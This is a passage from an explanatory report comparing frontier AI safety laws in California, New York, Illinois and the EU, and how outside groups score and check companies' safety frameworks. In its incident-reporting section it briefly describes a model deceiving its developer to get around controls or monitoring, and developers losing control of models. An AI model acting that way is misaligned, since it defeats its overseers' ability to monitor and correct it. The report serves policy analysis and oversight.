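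The California statute's threshold for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where "severe harm" starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that relabelled such a framework for California could leave out risks that the statute covers, which is one good reason to write a separate document.

### What a developer must publish

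A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting capability thresholds and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
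6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The company decides what to write under each heading. Alder, the invented company that tests its models with a fifty-question quiz, could describe the quiz under the second heading and its safety committee under the fourth. Under the fifth, a company could apparently write that it uses third parties only when it sees a need, because the law requires it to describe its approach.

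A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report has to cover little more than the release date, the model's intended uses and restrictions on use, the languages and output types it supports, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

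The public can compare these summaries with the framework. If a company promises to run a certain assessment before release and the report doesn't mention it, a reader has grounds to ask why. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

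Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or the justification.

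### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

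Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

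The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most dangerous model in the world, the theft alone would not qualify until somebody was hurt. Whether the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face had to be reported also depends on the definition. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, so the most plausible basis for a reporting duty is the deception category, which would require showing that OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself, not just attacked another company.

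The reports stay confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the office must publish anonymised, combined information about them every year. It may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates the Californian act.

Whistleblowers matter under this kind of law because most evidence of a broken commitment is inside the company. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for reporting it. The protection applies even if they are mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief.

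SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Employees outside the covered group, such as an engineer who notices a missing test but has no safety role, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same even without the report. The court can also make the company pay the employee's legal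 fees.

### Proving that a company broke its framework

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The act doesn't list the elements of that last violation, but its wording implies several.

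The attorney general would have to identify the company's framework and show that the company was a large frontier developer, which takes evidence about computing power and the previous year's revenue. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition about as well as its compliance framework does, so a regulator could argue that both are binding. The company could answer that the act refers only to the one framework it publishes to satisfy the statute.

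The remaining elements are that the version of the framework in force at the time of the alleged breach imposed a duty, that any condition attached to the duty had been met, and that the company didn't do what the duty required. Because the case is civil, the attorney general would ordinarily need to show only that all this was more likely than not.

A violation doesn't require proof that anyone was harmed or that the company meant to break its commitments. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements, so a company that honestly forgot to run a promised test has still failed to comply. The fine depends partly on how severe the lapse was. The act doesn't say how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that skips the same test for five models owes up to $1 million or up to $5 million.

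Getting the evidence may be harder than meeting the legal test. SB 53 does not itself give the attorney general power to inspect a developer's records or examine its models, so an investigation would depend on powers from other state laws, on whistleblowers, and on contradictions between the company's published documents.

The wording of a commitment also makes it much easier or harder to enforce. If a company promises to test every model for cyberattack ability before release, the attorney general needs a release date and proof that no test took place. If it promises "appropriate" tests before "major" releases, the attorney general has to prove that the release was major and the tests were inappropriate. The company will have its own interpretation of both terms, since it chose them.

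Birch, the invented company, put one model on open sale and restricted another with the same score. Its framework restricts models that give "substantial" help to attackers. SB 53 requires Birch to follow that rule but doesn't require it to treat like cases alike, so the inconsistency is not itself a violation. The attorney general could use the September memo as evidence that Birch knew what a score of 11 out of 20 meant. Birch would point to its March memo, in which it gave a reason for reading the score differently. A court might reject that reason, but it would first have to decide what "substantial" means, because the framework doesn't define it.

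Vague wording also carries some legal risk for the company. Its framework has to be a "compliant document" that describes how it approaches all ten subjects, and a page of general statements about taking safety seriously might not meet that requirement. The attorney general could then sue over the document instead of the conduct. But this would work only against the emptiest frameworks, because phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, do describe an approach, though a very flexible one.

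A company can also change the framework before it acts. Suppose Birch deletes the restriction on 1 June, releases the model on 2 June, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 30 June. It has met the 30-day deadline, but the public framework still contained the restriction for four weeks after Birch dropped it. The act's text supports two readings of whether Birch complied. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, since the act puts the duties to publish and to comply in one sentence. Birch could answer that the 30-day rule would make little sense if changes took effect only on publication.

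Amending a framework doesn't excuse an earlier breach. If Birch had released the model on 31 May and changed its framework the next day, the old version would still have applied to the release. The attorney general would need dated internal records to show whether the release or the amendment came first.

The ban on false statements offers another way to bring a case. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, and no frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If Birch told customers during those four weeks that it still restricted such models, it could be liable for the statement even if the amendment was valid. The exception protects a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The ban applies however little the framework promises,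 though a company can avoid it by keeping its statements about compliance to a minimum.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original text with one close to SB 53, with the same thresholds, ten subjects, release report and 30-day rule.

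The New York act is stricter in a few ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, counted from no later than when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In California, a company that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" the incident, but the New York rule leaves much less room for that argument.

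New York also has a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office that names their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of its costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and each day without one can cost them $1,000. They must summarize the risks from internal use every three months unless the office agrees otherwise. The office can also write regulations, including rules that require developers to publish or report more. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the framework or the other main duties, and up to $3 million for each later one.

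Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. It also doesn't require audits. However, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the amendment, has introduced another bill on third-party verification of a developer's compliance with its own framework.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. Large developers need a framework from 1 January 2028 and must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. The act protects covered employees and requires an anonymous reporting channel, much as California's law does, but it doesn't include California's special burden of proof for employers.

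Some duties in Illinois start earlier. Large developers need a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The incident-reporting rules appear to apply from then too, since they have no later date. Developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it has occurred. The penalties match New York's, but Illinois also penalizes failure to obtain an audit.

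Because the ten subjects are identical, a company can probably use one framework in all three states. That would save work, but from 2028 a single broken promise could violate three statutes. Each statute's duties add to those under other laws, so paying a fine in one state might not end the company's liability in the others.

### How the European rules differ

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties directly rather than through a company's own framework. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test, but the European Commission, which enforces these rules, expects them to cover only a few companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article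 55 requires those companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A company can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission appointed them as independent experts, and they revised the text over several rounds with comments from companies and civil society, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act.

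Companies that sign the Code still write their own frameworks and choose their own risk tiers, but the Code sets standards for both. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company must say what safeguards each tier would need, estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and it must justify that finding. Evaluations must be at least "state-of-the-art", so Alder's quiz would fail under the Code, though it would probably pass in California.

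The Code also lists risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. This probably explains why OpenAI's document for the Californian and European rules covers manipulation even though its voluntary framework doesn't.

A signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. It must do this at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or a major change casts doubt on the framework. The assessment must list every departure from the framework since the last assessment and explain the reasons for each. No American state requires a company to list its own breaches in this way, although Illinois will require auditors to describe material ones.

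The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives much more than a Californian official does. Signatories must send it their unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming the text. Before putting a model on the market, they must also send a report giving their reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all the test results relevant to the risks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Officials can therefore see what the model did instead of relying on the company's summary.

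The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. These include requesting information, getting access to models, and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This power to test models is the largest practical difference from SB 53, because it means the Commission doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower.

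Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, and a company that hasn't signed the Code can meet its duties in another way. In California, a company commits a violation simply by departing from its framework, while in Europe the Commission would have to connect the departure to a duty in the AI Act. If a company skipped a promised test but had equally good evidence from another one, it could be found in violation in California but not in Europe.

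The Code's incident rules are broader than the American ones. They cover deaths, serious harm to people's physical or mental health, permanent disruption of essential infrastructure and serious security breaches such as the theft of model weights, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A theft counts even if nobody is injured. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

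| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; the framework duty also requires revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
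| Required content | The company's approach to ten subjects | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | The same ten subjects | In the Code: measurable risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards for each tier, forecasts |
| Who reviews | Office of Emergency Services (incident reports); attorney general (violations) | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Independent auditor; emergency management agency; attorney general | AI Office |
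| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In the Code: two to 15 days |
| Changes to the framework | Publish within 30 days, with a justification | Same as California | Same as California | In the Code: give the AI Office the full text within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

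The penalties differ even more than the table suggests, because Article 101 of the AI Act ties the European maximum to the company's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue. A $1 million fine won't persuade such a company to delay a profitable model. The company might worry more about a public finding that it broke its commitments, and about the documents a lawsuit would reveal.

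### Whether these laws reward thin frameworks

Under the American laws, a company that promises more in its framework can be held to more. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model, and another promises only to consider it. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken its framework, so a lawyer protecting it would advise it to copy the second developer's wording. Over time, companies could settle on frameworks that cover all ten subjects but commit them to very little.

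California's legislators knew they were choosing weak regulation. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Companies can also limit their exposure to fines by keeping ambitious commitments in a voluntary document, as Anthropic did. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, though customers, employees and investors may still reward them for promising more.

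The main argument for letting companies write the content of their frameworks is that standards fixed in law would soon be out of date. If a 2025 statute had made ExploitBench the legal measure of cyber capability, the state's test couldn't have distinguished Astra, which got a perfect score, from a more dangerous model. Legislatures are slow to correct such mistakes. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended version won't take effect until about a year and a half later. A company can rewrite its tests in weeks, and it usually knows more than a legislator about what its models can do.

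This is a good argument against putting particular tests into a statute, but it doesn't justify having no minimum standard. The European Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, so the standard rises as methods improve. Companies may use other means if they can show equal or better results. Samwald and colleagues also wanted officials to interpret the Code's terms in light of their purpose, because the technology changes so fast. With this flexibility, companies can't know in advance exactly what the AI Office will accept, and the office needs officials who understand the technology well enough to disagree with the companies.

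New York's office could fix part of the problem without a new statute. Its power to write regulations expressly covers additional reporting and publication, so it could require companies to explain vague terms or disclose how they applied them. The act doesn't clearly let it demand stronger safeguards, so a company with a weak framework might have to describe it more fully but could keep the same commitments.

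## How outsiders score the documents

The American state laws let companies decide how much their frameworks promise, so researchers and campaigners score the frameworks to compare them. The scores make it easy to rank companies and to see whether a policy has become stronger or weaker. But each score depends on many small decisions, some of which other graders could reasonably make differently.

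Three assessments cover most of the leading developers. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of safety frameworks, for SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their models.

### From a passage to a score

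Graders start by choosing criteria. Stelling and colleagues based theirs on a scheme that adapts risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation for use in AI. They wrote 65 criteria in four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total score. Within each, they gave more weight to the practices they thought mattered most.

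They graded only a company's standing commitments and left out system cards and research papers, which may record something the company did only once. For Anthropic, they graded version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic's score is therefore based on a version that the company has since replaced.

For each criterion, the graders looked for the relevant passage and scored it from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 if it covers part of it with few details, 50 if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 if only minor gaps remain. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

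One criterion is whether the board of directors has a committee that oversees decisions about risk. OpenAI's framework names a Safety and Security Committee, which can require reports from management, and says that the board "may reverse a decision". Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 90 per cent on this criterion. Anthropic's policy said that its board "approves the RSP and receives Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports". They gave it 25 per cent because the board had a role but no designated risk committee.

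Some graders show companies their draft scores before finalising them. Wan and colleagues include this step in their account of their method, but Stelling and colleagues don't.

The last step is to weight the scores and add them up. The board committee criterion makes up half of the oversight score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion accounts for 2.5 per cent of the final score. OpenAI's score of 90 per cent adds 2.25 percentage points to its total, and Anthropic's 25 per cent adds about 0.6.

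### Low totals and a higher ceiling

Grading twelve frameworks on 65 criteria took 780 judgements. In the study's March 2026 revision, total scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. No company scored above 10 per cent on searching for kinds of risk not yet identified. The median score was 6 per cent for safeguards against losing control of a model and zero for having an executive risk officer.

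Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion. The only other criterion for oversight covers governing bodies outside the board. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on it for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI scored zero. A company with both OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust, for example, would score 82.5 per cent for oversight, while no actual company scored above 50 per cent. The same calculation across all 65 criteria gives 54 per cent, three times the median score.

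This ceiling is 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation. The authors suggest that companies can copy governance practices from banking or aviation, while some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, companies have less excuse for low governance scores, because they could appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team without new research.

The 54 per cent figure may still overstate what a leading developer could promise. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from outside the five developers that the paper classes as leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The paper acknowledges that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is under less pressure to keep its promises.

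SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, so their totals aren't comparable with these. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both lost points. xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had written that it "will" update its safety cases as it learned more about threats, but changed this to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". These before-and-after scores are the most informative, because the same graders applied the same criteria to both versions. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, so current totals may differ.

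### Letter grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of experts. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. The domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't.

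Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Of the eight companies that were also in the winter 2025 edition, only Meta improved, from D to D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades, and the other three kept the same grades.

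Some of this decline may come from changes in the index. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition but added two, on serious safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table, down from a C+, but as a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI is 0.02 points below the boundary.

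For the safety frameworks domain, the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but had its own panel assign the grades. The panel gave Anthropic a B−, which suggests a much better framework than SaferAI's score of 34 per cent does. Anthropic had rewritten its policy between the two assessments, but the panel criticised the new version for weakening the commitment to pause, so the rewrite probably doesn't explain the gap. More likely, the gap arose because SaferAI measures distance from a demanding ideal, while the panel's experts used their own sense of what a B or a C means. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D− although neither had published a framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams.

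### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, gives a company one point for each item it publishes from a list of 100. The items cover how the company built, tested and released its main model, and how people use it. They include the company's risk thresholds, its whistleblower policy and statistics on how often it enforces its usage policy. A company earns the point for publishing its thresholds regardless of how strict they are, so a high score is a sign of openness but not necessarily of safety.

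For the 2025 edition, the third, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, down from 14 the year before, and the team compiled reports for another six from public sources. The team also had an AI agent search for the same information about those six. For each company, the agent found material that people had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators and missed material that people had found on an average of eight. Researchers had to check the agent's findings because some only looked relevant. A zero in any of these indices can therefore mean either that a company published nothing relevant or that the grader missed what it published.

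Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to send a first response. After these exchanges, scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Companies both corrected the graders and updated their disclosures at this stage, so the increase doesn't show how often the graders had been wrong.

The final average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

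The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 can't show how much disclosure declined, because the researchers changed both the indicators and the group of companies they graded. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company no longer earns a point for saying that its language model is capable of "text generation". Individual cases are better evidence that some disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition, but not for 2025.

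The table compares the five companies that all three assessments cover. Because the indicators changed, the last column has the same problem as the averages.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Future of Life Institute: frameworks domain | Future of Life Institute: overall | Wan and colleagues: change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 per cent | B− | C+ (2.66) | −5 points |
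| OpenAI | 33 per cent | C+ | C (2.28) | −14 points |
| Meta | 21 per cent | C− | D+ (1.32) | −29 points |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20 per cent | C | C (2.01) | −6 points |
| xAI | 16 per cent | D | F (0.65) | New in 2025 |

### Whether another grader would agree

If two people give the same document very different scores, the result depends on who graded it. To test for this, Wan and colleagues had two team members independently score every indicator for every company. The scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85 per cent in each of the earlier editions.

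Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders will sometimes agree by luck. If most companies fail most criteria, two people who mark nearly everything as a fail will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders check a company against the same 100 criteria. One finds that it meets 20 and the other that it meets 30. They agree on 80 criteria, of which both pass the company on 15 and fail it on 65. If they had given the same numbers of passes at random, both would have given a pass 6 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.30) and a fail 56 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.70). Chance agreement is therefore 0.62, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the graders' 80 per cent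 agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The figures from the transparency index allow a rough estimate of its kappa. Before companies responded, the average score was about 31 out of 100. If both graders awarded points at that rate, they would have agreed by chance about 57 per cent of the time, so their actual agreement of 89.4 per cent gives a kappa of about 0.75. This is much higher than the invented graders' kappa, and it suggests that the indicators are clear enough for two trained people to apply in much the same way.

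Stelling and colleagues instead had one researcher score three of the dimensions and another score governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. This should make the scores more consistent, but it can't show how often graders would agree independently, because the reviewers had already seen the scores. The team doesn't give an agreement rate when describing this process, but it published more than 100,000 words of quotations, reasons and suggestions, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the passage and grade it again.

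Outsiders can't check how closely the reviewers on the Future of Life Institute's panel agree, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C in one domain could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and the other half an F. Publishing the range of grades without names would show how far the reviewers differed and still protect them.

Agreement between graders also doesn't prove that a score is right. Two graders with the same instructions can both give full marks to a promise that the company doesn't intend to keep.

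### How weights can reverse a ranking

Even if graders agree on every score, the ranking can depend on how they weight the criteria. On the two oversight criteria, OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its board committee and zero for governing bodies outside the board, while Anthropic scored 25 and 75. Stelling and colleagues weighted the two criteria equally, so Anthropic leads on oversight by 50 per cent to 45. If the board committee counted for 60 per cent and the other bodies for 40, OpenAI would lead by 54 to 45.

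The top of the overall ranking, where Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point, is just as sensitive to the weights. Anthropic scored higher on governance and OpenAI on identifying risks, so moving ten percentage points of weight from governance to identifying risks would put OpenAI ahead by about 33 to 32. This ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two companies.

Larger gaps between scores are more reliable. Cohere's best score in any dimension is 12 per cent, and Anthropic's worst is 21 per cent, so no change in the weights of the four dimensions could put Cohere ahead. Readers can trust the scores to separate strong frameworks from weak ones, but not to rank close competitors.

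Scores also depend on what graders count as evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues say that they graded only written commitments, and that Meta's were more explicit about how a model could cause harm and how the company would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind does better when graders also count safety research and system cards.

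### Objections to the scores

Companies can reasonably object that the field is too young for these standards. Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, often after accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that their criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural at this stage, which is a good reason not to read 34 per cent as a failure. The objection is a weaker defence for a company that scores far below its competitors, since they work in the same young field. It is strongest for risk analysis, where even the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 39 per cent.

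Developers that publish their models' weights complain more specifically that some criteria assume the company keeps control of its model. Stelling and colleagues give points for protecting weights from theft, which means little for a model that anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute considers whether companies prevent customers from removing safeguards through further training, which a developer can't supervise on other people's computers. Graders could report a separate total without the criteria that don't apply. But they should keep the criteria on testing before release, which matters more for an open model because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward.

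The complaint doesn't explain most of the low scores. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 and still published a safety framework, while Mistral has not published one. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the transparency index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Mistral was among the three lowest scorers, and Wan and colleagues graded it on Mistral Medium 3, which was not an open model.

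Another worry is that companies will write their documents to earn points. They clearly respond to scores. In 2024, when Stanford's index first asked companies to submit reports, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is mostly a success for an index of disclosure, because the public learns something every time a company earns a point. But a company can add a sentence about a board committee to its safety framework without giving the committee any real work. Naver scored 90 per cent on the board committee criterion and 10 per cent overall.

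Fines give companies an incentive to promise less, and ratings may offset it. Even if a company adds a commitment only to improve its score, a regulator can enforce that commitment once the company publishes it in a framework that the law makes binding.

The graders also have interests and opinions. The study discloses that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Two of the Future of Life Institute's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could oppose that ban and still be open about its risks. The institute publishes its evidence for each indicator, so readers who disagree with its priorities can still consider the other indicators separately.

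### What the text can and can't reveal

Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. Alder, the invented company with the fifty-question quiz, could earn points for having a numerical threshold and a clear procedure for its safety committee. The graders would have no criterion for marking it down because the quiz tests the wrong thing. The researchers acknowledge that a company could set its threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having one.

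A company's score may also not match its conduct. xAI's framework of August 2025 scored 75 per cent for its commitment to report risks publicly. A month before publishing it, xAI had released its model Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing test results in an earlier version of the framework. A company can also be more careful in practice than its documents suggest, perhaps because its lawyers prefer short documents. The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence, including lawsuits and news reports, but it still has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

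A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. A framework that scores 8 per cent contains few commitments that outsiders could hold the company to, however well the company behaves. One that scored 90 per cent would contain many specific promises, but outsiders would still need evidence from outside the document to find out whether the company had kept any of them.

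## How outsiders check whether companies kept their commitments

Outsiders check whether a company kept its commitments by comparing its framework with what it did. They seldom see inside the company, so they rely on system cards, release announcements, news reports and the company's answers to questions. The Midas Project does this continuously and records changes to developers' safety policies, and what it considers violations of those policies, on a dashboard called Watchtower.

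### From a promise to a verdict

To check a commitment, an outsider first copies down its exact wording and works out what would be visible from outside if the company had kept it. Suppose Alder, an invented company, promises to test every new model for cyberattack ability before release. Outsiders can't watch the test, but they can look for a cyber result in the system card and compare the card's date with the release date. If the card appears two weeks after the model, the checker can record late publication but not a missing test, because Alder may have run the test on time and written it up later.

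Outsiders also need the version of the policy that applied at the time of the conduct they are checking. xAI, which makes the Grok models, dated its Risk Management Framework 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025). On 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, it issued a new version to comply with that law (xAI, 2025), and it produced another dated 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). Watchdogs have to save each version with its date because companies often replace or move old documents.

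Before reaching a conclusion, the checker asks the company for its account. The response may supply a missing fact, and it usually shows what the checker and the company disagree about. The checker can then conclude that the company kept the commitment, that it broke it, or that outsiders can't tell. The third conclusion is right whenever the public evidence would look the same in either case.

### Sixteen companies and their White House pledges

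The largest check of this kind covers promises that predate most safety frameworks. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments.

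A company earned a point only if the researchers found a document from the company, by 31 December 2024, that showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and news reports didn't count. The researchers had to interpret some of the promises heavily before they could score them. For example, the companies had pledged to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection passed.

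The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Companies also did badly on inviting outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no models for generating them got the points automatically.

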